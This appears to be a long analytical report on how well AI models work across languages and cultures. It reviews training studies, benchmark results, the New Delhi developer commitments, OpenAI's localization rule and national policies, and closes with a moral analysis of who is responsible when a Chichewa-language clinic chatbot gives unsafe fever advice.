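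The researchers trained three open models. Consistency in the table is chance-corrected agreement between languages (κ), and each cell shows the result before and after training.

| | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, multiple choice | 0.31 → 0.41 | 0.41 → 0.48 | 0.58 → 0.66 |
| Consistency, free answers | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.11 → 0.14 | 0.24 → 0.28 |
| Answers matching the stated user's country | 42.4% → 43.2% | 49.9% → 43.1% | 58.4% → 55.9% |
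| Local knowledge, the eight training countries | 62.7% → 62.4% | 69.8% → 62.0% | 72.7% → 71.1% |
| Local knowledge, other countries | 59.5% → 59.8% | 62.2% → 56.7% | 65.7% → 63.3% |

The consistency scores come from prompts that didn't state the user's nationality. The method is meant for prompts that do state it, and on those, training raised average consistency by 0.05 to 0.09.

Llama lost the most local knowledge. Resck and colleagues suspect that its answers were tied most strongly to the prompt's language, so training had more to override. They also tried a variant that gives more weight to languages in which the model is confident and skips close votes. This variant recovered most of the loss. With it, 48.2% of answers matched the user's country, and the knowledge scores were 67.9% and 60.3%.

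Making answers consistent across languages can make them fit local users less well. Resck and colleagues describe training prompts that don't say who the user is, so the model also learns to give a Korean speaker it knows nothing about the same answer as a Spanish speaker, even though baseball may be the better guess in Korean. They accept that adapting to the language is often right when there is no other information, and they recommend the method only where the user's identity is explicit. They also warn that someone could replace the consensus with a target of their choice and impose one culture's answers in every language.

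### Training on local people's ratings

Guo and colleagues used the same kind of preference training but based it on human ratings. Native speakers (two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese) rated 31,700 answers to 3,490 questions about culture, and the researchers trained the models to favor the highest-rated answer over the lowest-rated one. On a ten-point scale, Gemma 2 9B rose from 6.49 to 6.89 on Chinese culture, from 5.33 to 5.84 on Arab culture and from 5.09 to 5.28 on Japanese culture. Mistral 7B rose only from 2.34 to 2.35 on Japanese culture.

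Guo and colleagues conclude that ratings do little to improve models that lack basic knowledge of a culture. This is plausible, but their results only partly support it, since Llama 3.1 8B started at just 3.78 on Chinese culture and made one of the largest gains, to 4.88.

C-3PO is cheaper because it needs no raters, but it rewards agreement whether or not the shared answer is right. Ratings show the model which answers local people prefer. After training on ratings, most of the models improved on BLEnD questions in Chinese and Arabic, whereas C-3PO lowered Llama's and Gemma's BLEnD scores. However, very few people provided the ratings. A second group of raters largely agreed with the first, but two people can't represent everyone in China.

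Raters can also choose only from the answers a model offers. If someone writes that they are struggling with a loss and every answer is secular, a religious rater cannot ask for a religious one. When Zhang and colleagues generated four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets on average included one with traditional values. Asking a single model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. The team then used this approach to collect 233,319 comparisons in five countries.

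### Who writes the data

Both kinds of training need questions about culture, which are much rarer in post-training data than in pre-training data. Having native speakers write the questions helps but doesn't guarantee cultural content. Guo and colleagues searched the volunteer-written Aya dataset by hand and judged 27% of the Chinese questions, 18% of the Japanese and 3% of the Arabic to be culturally relevant. Sahu and colleagues reported a much higher figure for Aya as a whole, but they defined cultural content more broadly.

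In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2025) combined three ways of collecting data. They first extracted items such as dishes, festivals and landmarks from Wikidata for 29 countries. They then had Gemini 1.5 Pro suggest up to 300 more for each country and topic, and native annotators checked the least-searched 30%. Finally, they asked people in nine countries for foods, clothes and festivals that the first two methods had missed, which added about 200 items per topic.

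The design favors breadth over depth. Landmarks and historical events, which are already well documented, make up about 90% of the data. The direct contributions, which were most likely to uncover undocumented customs, covered only nine countries. An item needed approval from only one of three annotators, which protects regional customs but lets more mistakes through. The paper says contributors received fair pay but gives no rate, so others can't use it to plan a budget. The researchers used the collection to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o mention American items far more than those of most other countries, but they didn't test whether training on the collection improves a model.

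Fair pay doesn't settle who owns such knowledge. A woman can consent to sharing her own recipe, but it's less clear that she can consent on her village's behalf to sharing a ceremony. *Aligning AI with Culture*, in Communications of the ACM, lists consent, privacy, data ownership and control of the finished model as possible sources of conflict. One answer it describes is Masakhane, an African research network with over 1,000 participants from 30 countries, in which local communities manage the research. Releasing data openly makes such control harder to keep. Because Aya is open, the CARE team could reuse questions that Aya's volunteers wrote, but those volunteers can't decide who trains on their work next.

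### Redesigned and national models

In *CALM*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead redesigned the model, adding components to Qwen3 32B that separate the task from explicit cultural concepts, such as honorifics, and from subtler signals, such as tone. Specialised parts of the network process the cultural information. The system then checks whether its draft fits the culture it inferred from the request, and revises the draft if it doesn't.

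CALM scored 89.1 on judging statements about customs, below GPT-4's 93.1. It did better than GPT-4 at recognising hate speech as people in five countries see it, with 83.7% accuracy against 78.2%. On social bias it beat GPT-4o by 20 points, but it beat BERT, a far smaller model from 2018 trained for the task, by only 2.5 points. Shen and colleagues credit CALM's design rather than its size. But the score on customs rose from 76.8 with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to 89.1 with a 32-billion-parameter one, so size matters too. CALM also needs over 67 gigabytes of memory to run, and these tests don't show whether it gives better advice.

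National and regional projects train or adapt whole models for local use. India's government launched BharatGen in 2024. Its Param 1 model has 2.9 billion parameters, and 25% of its training data is in Indian languages, compared with about 0.01% for large mainstream models, according to Communications of the ACM. Frontier models train on far more text in total, however, so the difference in the amount of Indian-language text is smaller than these percentages suggest. SEA-LION, from the national programme AI Singapore, is a family of models for Southeast Asian languages.

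There is little evidence that such models beat frontier models on local tasks, and some evidence that they don't. Guo and colleagues tested Swallow, a series of open models that received further training on Japanese text. This training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on Japanese culture from 2.63 to 5.69. Training on preference ratings then raised it to 6.01, just above the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B at 5.82. But the 70-billion-parameter Swallow scored 7.30, below GPT-4o at 8.27 and DeepSeek V3 at 8.45. All of these models are now old. In the more recent XL-SafetyBench, even the best local model identified far fewer cultural problems than Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hospital in Jakarta considering SEA-LION would need to test it against a current frontier model.

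Besides local knowledge, local control, lower running costs and the chance to develop products at home may justify building a national model, even one that scores lower. Adapting an existing model, as Swallow does, can provide some of these benefits for much less than training from scratch.

### One budget, six languages

No developer can fix every language at once, so someone has to decide which languages to fund first. In an example with invented figures, a developer can afford six packages of local data, ratings and tests. Each package halves the error rate in one language, and every user asks one question a month that depends on culture.

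- **Most errors prevented:** buy whichever package prevents the most errors.
- **Worst-off first:** always spend on the language with the highest error rate.
- **Minimum standard:** bring every language to 20% or lower, then prevent as many errors as possible.

The last three columns show the error rate after spending, with the number of packages in brackets.

| Language | Users | Error rate now | Most errors prevented | Worst-off first | Minimum standard |
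|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 100 million | 8% | 2% (2) | 8% (0) | 4% (1) |
| Hindi | 60 million | 12% | 3% (2) | 12% (0) | 6% (1) |
| Indonesian | 40 million | 16% | 4% (2) | 8% (1) | 16% (0) |
| Swahili | 10 million | 24% | 24% (0) | 12% (1) | 12% (1) |
| Yoruba | 4 million | 32% | 32% (0) | 8% (2) | 16% (1) |
| Dzongkha | 200,000 | 48% | 48% (0) | 12% (2) | 12% (2) |
| **Errors prevented per month** | | | 16.2 million | 5.4 million | 9.5 million |
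| **Highest error rate** | | 48% | 48% | 12% | 16% |

Under the first rule, the developer spends nothing on the three languages with the highest error rates, and under the second it spends nothing on Spanish or Hindi, which together have three quarters of the users. Two packages prevent 6 million errors a month in Spanish but only 72,000 in Dzongkha. The results of the third rule depend heavily on where the developer sets the standard. If the standard were 25% instead of 20%, two packages would be enough to meet it, and total errors prevented would rise to 13.5 million.

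The result also depends on how well the packages work. If a model has little information about Bhutan, each package might cut the Dzongkha error rate by only a quarter. Reaching the 20% standard would then take four packages instead of two, leaving none for Spanish or Hindi. The number of users also depends on the error rate, since a chatbot that gets almost half of its answers wrong in Dzongkha will probably attract few Dzongkha speakers.

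## What developers have promised and governments require

When developers have to choose between languages such as Spanish, Swahili and Dzongkha, they largely decide on their own. Few governments require a model to work well in their country's languages or fit its customs. In February 2026, a group of AI companies made a joint promise on the subject in New Delhi, but it is voluntary and leaves most of the details to them.

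### The New Delhi commitments

The promise came from the India AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of international meetings on AI and the first in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The first meeting, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, focused on the existential risks of advanced AI, but by the New Delhi summit the emphasis had shifted to AI's practical effects (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). On 19 February, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments.

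The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, lists eleven participants: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere, and four Indian developers, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket. The list may be one short, because Vaishnaw called twelve leaders to the stage, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). (The transcript also turns BharatGen into "Bharat Jain", whom the summary above it describes as an individual. If speech-recognition software did this, it is a neat example of the problem the companies were promising to work on.)

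Under the first commitment, participants will share anonymised data on how people use AI, to help governments make policy on jobs and skills. The second is called "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". According to the news agency IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), participants will work with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for testing AI in under-represented languages and cultural contexts. The aim is for AI to perform better for diverse populations, and the companies keep "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies".

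On this account, the companies have promised to help build tests. The account mentions no specific languages, no minimum score, and no duty to run the tests on the companies' own models, publish the results or fix any problems they find. The Asia Group reports that companies are to meet the first commitment, publishing their usage data, by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, but it gives no deadline for the second. A company could pay for one good Hindi benchmark and never run its chatbot on it. That would serve the stated aim poorly, but the company could plausibly argue that it had kept its word.

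Others have read more into the second commitment than IANS, whose account doesn't mention safety tests. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the advisory firm DGA Group, describes it as extending safety tests to multilingual capabilities, and Fortune (2026) reported both commitments under the heading "A pair of safety commitments". The difference matters because, as XL-SafetyBench showed, a model can be good at noticing cultural mistakes and still give unsafe answers to many harmful requests. A company that tested only for cultural mistakes or only for unsafe answers could claim to have kept the commitment on one reading but not on the other.

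None of the eleven participants is Chinese, and few Chinese delegates attended the summit. But Chinese developers currently dominate the field of open models, which DGA Group expects much of the Global South to welcome because they cost less and deployers can adapt them to local needs. Many of the people the second commitment is meant to help may therefore use models from developers that didn't join it.

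Separately, 89 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's New Delhi Declaration. According to DGA Group, the final text leaves out the word "inclusivity", although inclusivity was a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech. The Trusted AI Commons, a collection of shared tools and benchmarks planned under the declaration, could help with the second commitment, but it hadn't opened to the public when DGA Group wrote about it in February.

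### From promise to practice

The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. Under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which began in February 2025, organisations describe their safety practices and the OECD publishes the reports. The OECD will use the reports it received by 1 September 2026 in its next review. Having the reports in one place makes it easier for outsiders to compare companies. But the companies write the reports themselves, and a description of how a company tests its model in Swahili doesn't show how well the model performed.

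Some signatories' work does address the second commitment. Uppadhyay and colleagues at Microsoft Research India cite it in their audit of multilingual benchmarks, which helps every developer see where tests are missing. The audit also points to a difficulty in checking promises, because when a language appears in only one dataset, no second test can confirm a good result. But the audit covers public benchmarks and doesn't show whether Microsoft's own models have improved.

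Around the time of the summit, Anthropic announced work on locally relevant evaluations with three organisations that work in India: Karya (data collection), Digital Green (farming advice) and Adalat AI (court records). Such partners could supply questions that a translator might not think of. Their influence on the tests depends on what Anthropic lets them decide.

A local partner can have a limited role in joint testing by governments. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines Kenya's part in the tests that Singapore's AI Safety Institute led in ten languages. Kenya graded the Swahili responses and wrote the analysis of them, while Singapore built the tools and led the overall analysis. Kenya didn't choose the models or define the measures, and the records don't show that it had a right to repeat the tests. The paper classifies this as "extractive collaboration".

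That label seems harsh, since the institutes discussed the categories of harm together and Kenyans interpreted their own results. But the distinction behind it is useful. If Kenyan officials were worried about advice on malaria, a partner who only graded answers couldn't add a question about it. An AI company could work with local people in the same way, and the New Delhi commitments are flexible enough to allow it.

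### The industry's advice on testing

The Frontier Model Forum, through which leading developers cooperate on safety, refers to the New Delhi commitments in its July 2026 brief on multilingual tests. The brief covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and advanced cyberattacks, but much of its advice could apply to tests of ordinary advice too. Because no developer can test more than 7,000 languages in depth, the Forum suggests dividing them into three tiers:

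| Tier | Languages | What the tier provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A high-priority set, which developers choose by number of speakers, presence of dangerous groups, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources | Full capability |
| 2 | Additional languages | Basic capability |
| 3 | Low-resource languages | A minimum level of safety, plus targeted research |

The third tier resembles the minimum-standard rule in the example of one budget and six languages, but the Forum doesn't suggest where to set the minimum. It also doesn't say which languages belong in which tier, so two companies could both follow the advice and put Bengali in different tiers.

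The Forum recommends testing for deliberate misuse in more languages than ordinary use would justify, since an attacker can pick any language. A language with few speakers, such as Dzongkha, could therefore get careful tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but none of whether it gives good advice on something like a tax form.

The Forum's advice on method fits the evidence from earlier studies. It recommends that experts who are native speakers write the tests, and that developers check LLM judges separately in each language. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because an unsafe answer could come from a weakness in the model or in the filters around it. Finally, it advises developers to report results by language, type of harm and method of questioning, rather than as a single score, and to report how often human raters disagreed.

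Following this advice would be expensive. A developer testing ten languages, five types of harm and three ways of asking would have 150 combinations to cover. With 100 prompts for each combination and two people grading every response, it would need 30,000 ratings. For these subjects, the graders must know both the language and a field such as biology, and the Forum acknowledges that such people are scarce. Export controls on sensitive technical information can also restrict who may see the questions.

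Developers have good reason to keep such questions private, since the questions could help an attacker. Outsiders will therefore have to rely on summaries, and the Forum wants common rules on what those should disclose about methods and overall results. Secrecy is much harder to justify for a test of table manners or school history. The Forum offers its recommendations as advice, and the brief doesn't report which developers already follow them or how their models perform.

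### OpenAI's rule for local versions

In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI makes a more specific promise about what localization may change. The company argues that few countries can develop frontier models themselves, so most will want to adapt an existing one. At the time, it was piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum and teaching methods, and exploring pilots with other countries.

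The central rule is that localization may affect "language or tone" but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". OpenAI also promises to tell users when a country's law has forced it to leave something out. The response must state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it, and must identify anything added. For example, if a country banned the publication of opinion polls in the week before an election and a user there asked who was ahead, ChatGPT could leave out the latest polls but would have to say that it had done so because of the law.

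These promises apply to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. A separate set of "red-line principles" applies to every deployment and rules out uses such as persecution and mass surveillance. If a ministry builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model, the red lines apply, but the promise to label each omission doesn't clearly extend to it.

The line between tone and facts is clear in many cases. A local version can replace 911 with 112 where that is the correct emergency number, and it can suggest a main course other than beef in Chennai without changing any factual claim about beef. The line is harder to draw in school history. Estonian pupils learn that the Soviet Union occupied their country in 1940, while the Russian government maintains that Estonia joined lawfully. A tutor that follows the Estonian curriculum will probably spend more time on Soviet deportations than one designed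 for another country. That difference could count as a reasonable choice of subject or as a change in the balance of facts.

OpenAI could reply that both versions should give a pupil the same facts in answer to the same question, and an outsider could check this by asking both. The rule helps less with the question about a sister's abortion, because a moral judgement is neither tone nor fact. OpenAI says that a locally relevant system should reflect "cultural norms and values", which seems to allow some variation, but it doesn't explain how much.

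The February statement describes aims and a pilot but gives no results. It relies on the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, as it stood before OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026.

### What governments require

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) is the most comprehensive comparison of national policies and covers 135 countries and jurisdictions, using data from November 2023 to September 2025. Of these, 47 had a framework, such as a law, strategy or set of guidelines, that addresses cultural and linguistic diversity in AI, compared with 72 that had one on retraining workers. In most of the 47, the framework promotes diversity in general terms. Few countries require developers or deployers to train systems on diverse data or make them adaptable to different cultures.

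Governments pay even less attention to what happens when a system fails. According to Adams and colleagues, frameworks on this subject seldom provide a remedy for people whose culture an AI system misrepresents, or call for studies of how AI affects minority languages. A Quechua speaker in Peru who got dangerous advice because a chatbot misunderstood a local term might have a claim under general consumer law, but probably not under a rule about language or culture.

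Governments have been somewhat more willing to fund projects than to set rules. Adams and colleagues found government-led initiatives on cultural and linguistic diversity in 52 countries, and this was one of the few subjects where initiatives outnumbered frameworks. Singapore is spending 70 million Singapore dollars on models for Southeast Asia, and its SEA-LION project supports 13 regional languages. Kenya's AI strategy for 2025–2030 includes research on chatbots that speak local languages. The German government backs the AI Language Proficiency Monitor, which aims to track leading models in up to 200 languages. It could put pressure on developers by comparing their models on the same tests, although language proficiency is only part of cultural robustness.

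New Zealand comes closer to imposing a duty. In its guidance, the government tells public agencies to assess how generative AI affects Māori, Pacific peoples and ethnic communities, to consult Māori tribes, and to respect Māori control over data. These instructions apply to agencies that use AI, so they don't bind the company that trained the model. They could still affect that company indirectly, because an agency that has to assess the effects on Māori will want evidence from its supplier, and a developer with none might lose the contract.

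The Index measures policies rather than their effects, and a written framework may change nothing. Across all subjects, Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases where a framework was active, and in 45% of cases in the Global South. Of the 197 AI-related frameworks that governments approved during the period, 150 were non-binding. The data also stop almost five months before the New Delhi summit, so they exclude newer laws.

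Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, argues in a foreword to the Index that countries in the Global South often lack binding rules because they depend on technologies they can't yet replace, which leaves them with little bargaining power. This is plausible for a country such as Bhutan, where a developer might withdraw its product rather than pay to support Dzongkha. It is a weaker explanation for India, which chose a voluntary agreement despite its huge number of potential users. The Asia Group describes India's approach as putting innovation, development and inclusion ahead of prescriptive rules. DGA Group reports that the American delegation opposed any international mandate on AI governance.

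Another reason to be cautious about binding rules, unrelated to power, is that tests of cultural robustness are still unreliable. If a law had required a minimum score on a translated version of MMLU, developers would have had a strong incentive to raise that score, even though the test measures little knowledge of local customs. Requiring developers to test their models and publish the results would carry less of this risk, because it would leave room for better tests.

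### What would show that a promise was kept

In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026), four policy specialists welcome the New Delhi commitments but warn that they could become a "box-checking exercise". A company could test its model in Tagalog and still know little about how the model answers questions on reproductive health in the Philippines, where stigma affects what people ask. Likewise, a set of health questions for testing models, if translated from English, might barely mention tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in most Western countries.

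Bhatia and colleagues also object to how companies involve outsiders. Companies consult local experts only occasionally, often late, and seldom explain what they changed as a result. Some give researchers special access to their models, but the company chooses who gets it. Bhatia and colleagues cite Samiksha as a better example. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed this set of tests with Indian community health workers, who could explain which words patients use and how long an answer they want.

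Amnesty International went further in its criticism of the summit, arguing that voluntary pledges are no substitute for enforceable regulation that prevents rights violations and gives people a remedy, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). Its examples were predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare systems, where a mistake can deprive someone of their freedom or income. The case for enforceable rules is stronger when a hospital or welfare office deploys a model than when a chatbot using the same model suggests an unsuitable dinner.

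Bhatia and colleagues want evaluators who are independent of the companies, legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, and regular publication of companies' own results. They also want companies to tell the communities they consult what has improved and by how much. For the promises in this section, the evidence might look like this:

| Promise | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
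|---|---|---|
| Help build tests for under-represented languages | The tests, or a detailed description if they must stay private, and who chose the questions | A number of partners or workshops |
| Make AI work better across languages and cultures | Results for old and new models on the same local questions, by language, next to local people's scores | A higher average across all languages |
| Keep the facts the same in local versions | Answers from the local and standard versions to questions that outsiders chose | A statement that the rule applies |
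| Tell users what local law has removed | Outside checks on many questions about restricted subjects | One example of a notice |

Outsiders would also need to know which languages a company tested but left out of its report. If a company tested 40 languages and published only the best 15, its report could be misleading even if every number were accurate. A Hausa speaker, for example, can't tell what to expect from Anthropic's partial list of Global MMLU scores.

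Anyone who wants to show improvement since February 2026 needs results from the models available then. Developers eventually retire old models, so a company or an outside group would have to run the tests before that happens or save the models' answers to grade later.

Even a clearly higher Swahili score in 2027 wouldn't show that the promise caused the improvement, because models have been getting better at most languages anyway. Comparing signatories with developers that didn't sign would help. If Chinese models improved just as much in Swahili, the promise probably made little difference. The comparison would be imperfect, though, because any developer could use a public benchmark or dataset that the signatories had paid for, and the promise would then have helped users of Chinese models too.

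## Whether developers are responsible for cultural robustness

The law requires little of developers and their promises are vague, so most of their duties to people in other cultures have to be justified on moral grounds. Anyone who says that developers are responsible needs to explain what creates the duty, what it requires, who shares it and where it stops. The hypothetical case below makes these questions easier to answer.

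A clinic in rural Malawi offers its patients a chatbot they can text. A six-person firm in the capital, Lilongwe, built it on an American developer's frontier model. In its instructions, the firm told the model that it works for a clinic, but not where the clinic is. A mother writes in Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language, that her three-year-old son has a fever. The chatbot tells her to give him paracetamol and plenty to drink, and to see a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days. That would be reasonable advice for a healthy three-year-old in Ohio, but in Malawi, where malaria is common, a child with a fever needs a malaria test within a day because the disease can become life-threatening that quickly. The mother waits, and her son ends up in hospital.

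The developer might owe Chichewa speakers any of four things:

| Duty | What it would require here |
|---|---|
| Disclose gaps | Tell deployers that nobody has tested the model's medical advice in Chichewa and that it tends to assume patients live in a rich country |
| Meet a minimum safety standard | Keep dangerous errors below a set rate in every language the model answers in, or have it refer such questions to a nurse |
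| Repair known failures where the product is sold | Correct the fever advice once someone reports it, because the developer has paying customers in Malawi |
| Reach equal quality everywhere | Give a mother in Malawi advice as good as a mother in Ohio gets |

Meeting one of these duties can make another harder to meet. A developer could satisfy the safety standard by having the model decline every medical question in Chichewa. That would have sent this mother to the clinic in time, but it would also widen the gap between Malawi and Ohio.

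### Six grounds for a duty

The usual arguments each combine a claim about developers with a moral principle.

| Ground | Claim about developers | Moral principle |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable harm | They can predict that their models will give some people dangerous advice because of where those people live. | If you can predict that your product will hurt people, and can prevent it at reasonable cost, you should. |
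| Control over training | Only they can change what the model learns. | If only you can fix a fault in something you made, you should fix it. |
| General-purpose sales | They sell the model as suitable for almost anything. | A seller should make the product fit the description or change the description. |
| Profit | They earn money from people's data or custom. | If you gain from people, you owe them fair terms. |
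| Promises | They have said publicly that they will improve. | You should keep promises that others rely on. |
| Fair access | Their models are becoming a basic technology, like electricity. | Birthplace shouldn't decide who gets a decent version of a basic technology. |

The developer could have predicted this type of mistake, though not this mother's message. For *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 requests for help from people whose circumstances rule out the obvious advice. "See a doctor", for example, is little use to someone six hours from the nearest clinic. The requests are set in over 80 regions and only hint at these circumstances. An LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 (best). Social safety means that the user's family, employer or community wouldn't punish them for following the advice.

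| Model | Understood the situation | User could follow the advice | Physical safety | Social safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.41 | 4.17 | 3.48 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.18 | 3.63 | 3.08 | 2.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 2.99 | 2.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.87 | 2.92 | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.73 | 2.45 |

All 15 models in the study were better at understanding people's situations than at advising on them. Scores were 24% lower for advice on average, and 5% lower for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Opus 4.8 gave much more practicable advice than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its advice was no safer, so a developer can't assume that its next model will solve the problem. The study doesn't show how often a clinic's patients would get dangerous advice, because it deliberately covers people in very difficult circumstances, such as war or statelessness. It also has no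 comparison group of people with more freedom, for whom the models might have scored badly too. But developers can see that this kind of harm is likely without knowing the exact rate.

Developers could once have pleaded ignorance. A similar plea appears in the debate over who should pay for climate change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice*, some philosophers think it unfair to charge countries for emissions before 1990, when it wasn't widely known that greenhouse gases could change the climate. Others reply that a country can be liable for harm without being morally at fault. AI developers could plead ignorance only for a short time, because by 2023 Durmus and colleagues had shown that a model's default opinions were closer to those of people in some countries than in others.

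The argument from control is weaker here than it looks, because the developer wasn't the only one who could have prevented the mistake. If the firm had added "The clinic is in rural Malawi, where malaria is common" to its instructions, the chatbot would probably have told the mother to get a test. The argument applies better to faults that remain after a deployer has taken sensible precautions. For example, if the model misreads the Chichewa word for a symptom, a six-person firm in Lilongwe can't retrain it.

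The term "general-purpose" also promises less than it seems to. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses it for models that apply to a wide range of tasks, not necessarily a wide range of people. An argument based on this description therefore needs further support, such as the fact that the developer accepts customers in Malawi and that its model answers in fluent Chichewa without any warning. Both encourage people to trust the model. But the developer could meet its obligation by correcting the description, so this argument mainly supports disclosure.

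Profiting from customers is a good reason for a developer to have a duty to repair. The developer collects a fee whenever the chatbot answers a patient. It chose to sell its model in Malawi, whereas critics of making beneficiaries pay for climate change object that people often can't help benefiting.

Profit from data is a much worse reason, at least if the debt depends on how much data people supplied. Developers would then owe most to English speakers, whom they already serve best, and almost nothing to Chichewa speakers. Decolonial critics of AI would say that the terms on which people contribute matter more than the amount. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac argue that parts of the industry repeat colonial patterns of extraction. Their examples include poorly paid data workers, and companies that test systems in countries with weaker legal protection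 before using them at home. If a developer paid Malawians very little to rate answers and used the ratings to improve its model for Americans, it would owe those raters more than an amount based on their country's share of the web.

A promise commits a company only to what it agreed to do. A company could honour the New Delhi commitments without checking the fever advice, and one that didn't sign them would have no duty on this ground.

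Fair access is the only ground that supports fully equal quality, but it doesn't explain why developers should be the ones to provide it. Telephone companies serve remote villages at a loss mostly because a regulator makes them, and other customers or taxpayers usually cover the cost. Medicines raise the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an estimate that drug companies historically spent about 90% of their research money on about 10% of diseases, and it describes two proposals to change their incentives. Thomas Pogge's Health Impact Fund would pay companies according to how much their drugs improve health, and Nicole Hassoun's proposal would publicly rate companies on what they do for the world's poor. Either idea could be adapted to reward developers for verified improvements in how well their models work in languages such as Chichewa.

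The table shows how far each argument goes.

| Ground | Disclose gaps | Minimum safety | Repair where sold | Equal quality everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable harm | Yes | Yes | Dangerous failures only | No |
| Control over training | Yes | Yes | Failures that deployers can't fix | No |
| General-purpose sales | Yes | For advertised uses | Until the developer corrects the description | No |
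| Profit from custom | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Promises | If promised | If promised | If promised | If promised |
| Fair access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with governments |

The first four arguments do not require equal quality, because they concern how the developer treats each customer, not how customers compare with each other. If the chatbot gave the mother safe and useful advice, she would have little to complain about on these grounds, even if a mother in Ohio got slightly better advice.

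### Who has to put it right

Even if the developer has a duty, others may share it. The political philosopher David Miller asks who should help people in need. *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities* (Brooks, 2011) quotes him as saying that when people are suffering in morally unacceptable ways, we are "morally bound to hold somebody" responsible for relieving them. Miller lists six connections that can make an agent responsible: moral responsibility (being to blame), outcome responsibility (having produced the result, with or without fault), causal responsibility, benefit, capacity to help, and ties of community. The table applies them to the fever case and combines outcome and causal responsibility.

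| Connection | Developer | Firm in Lilongwe | Clinic | Government of Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To blame | If it knew about the default and said nothing | For not testing questions about malaria | For not having a nurse check the answers | For setting no rules, perhaps |
| Brought it about | Trained the default | Left out the location | Offered the chatbot to patients | Hardly |
| Benefited | Usage fees | The clinic's contract | Staff time | Some savings |
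| Able to help | Can fix the model for every clinic | Can fix this chatbot tonight | Can warn patients today | Can issue guidelines and rules |
| Shares a community | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every party has several connections to the boy. Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, quotes Miller's admission that "there is no algorithm" for weighing them, so people have to rely on their intuitions. Miller's theory is also about nations. Brooks argues that it should extend to other groups with a shared identity, such as the Catholic Church, but applying it to a company that sells software extends it further. The connections apply quite well to such a company, except for community.

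Brooks makes a more relevant objection in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, which is that Miller's theory can leave those who caused the suffering without a duty to relieve it. If capacity counted most in the fever case, the developer might have to do all the work while the firm that skipped the tests did nothing. One way round this is to decide who acts first separately from who pays. The firm can change its instructions within minutes, so it should do that whoever was at fault, and the parties can decide afterwards who pays the hospital bill.

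Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, starts from a different problem, that sometimes nobody in particular is to blame. Her example is the clothing trade. One American retailer, J.C. Penney, had over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries, and many of the factory owners at the end of the supply chain were close to bankruptcy. Under what she calls the liability model, we blame the agent whose actions caused the harm. This works for a manager who has workers beaten, but it doesn't explain why abusive factories are so common, because most of the people involved are following normal business practice.

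Young therefore adds a social connection model, in which everyone who contributes to an unjust system shares a duty to change it. This duty is forward-looking, and people can meet it only by acting together. Cultural gaps in AI often arise in a similar way. Developers train on the text available, researchers write tests in English, and companies spend where their customers are. None of them needs to intend harm to Chichewa speakers. *Young's Social Connection Model and Corporate Responsibility* applies her model to companies that outsource, subcontract or work through apps, whose partners are neither employees nor strangers. A developer has this kind of relationship with a small firm that pays to use its model.

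Young later suggested four things that help decide who should do what: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. The developer has the most power over the model and can most easily absorb the cost of changing it. The mother and the clinic's nurses have the strongest interest in better answers. A nurses' association or the health ministry may already be able to organise people. Young holds that even victims share the responsibility, partly because they know things that others don't. She cites research that found that factory inspections organised by employers often fail when workers have no real part in them. By the same logic, nurses in Malawi should help write the tests. The weakness of Young's model is that it gives little guidance on how much each party must do, so all of them can agree that they share responsibility and wait for someone else to begin.

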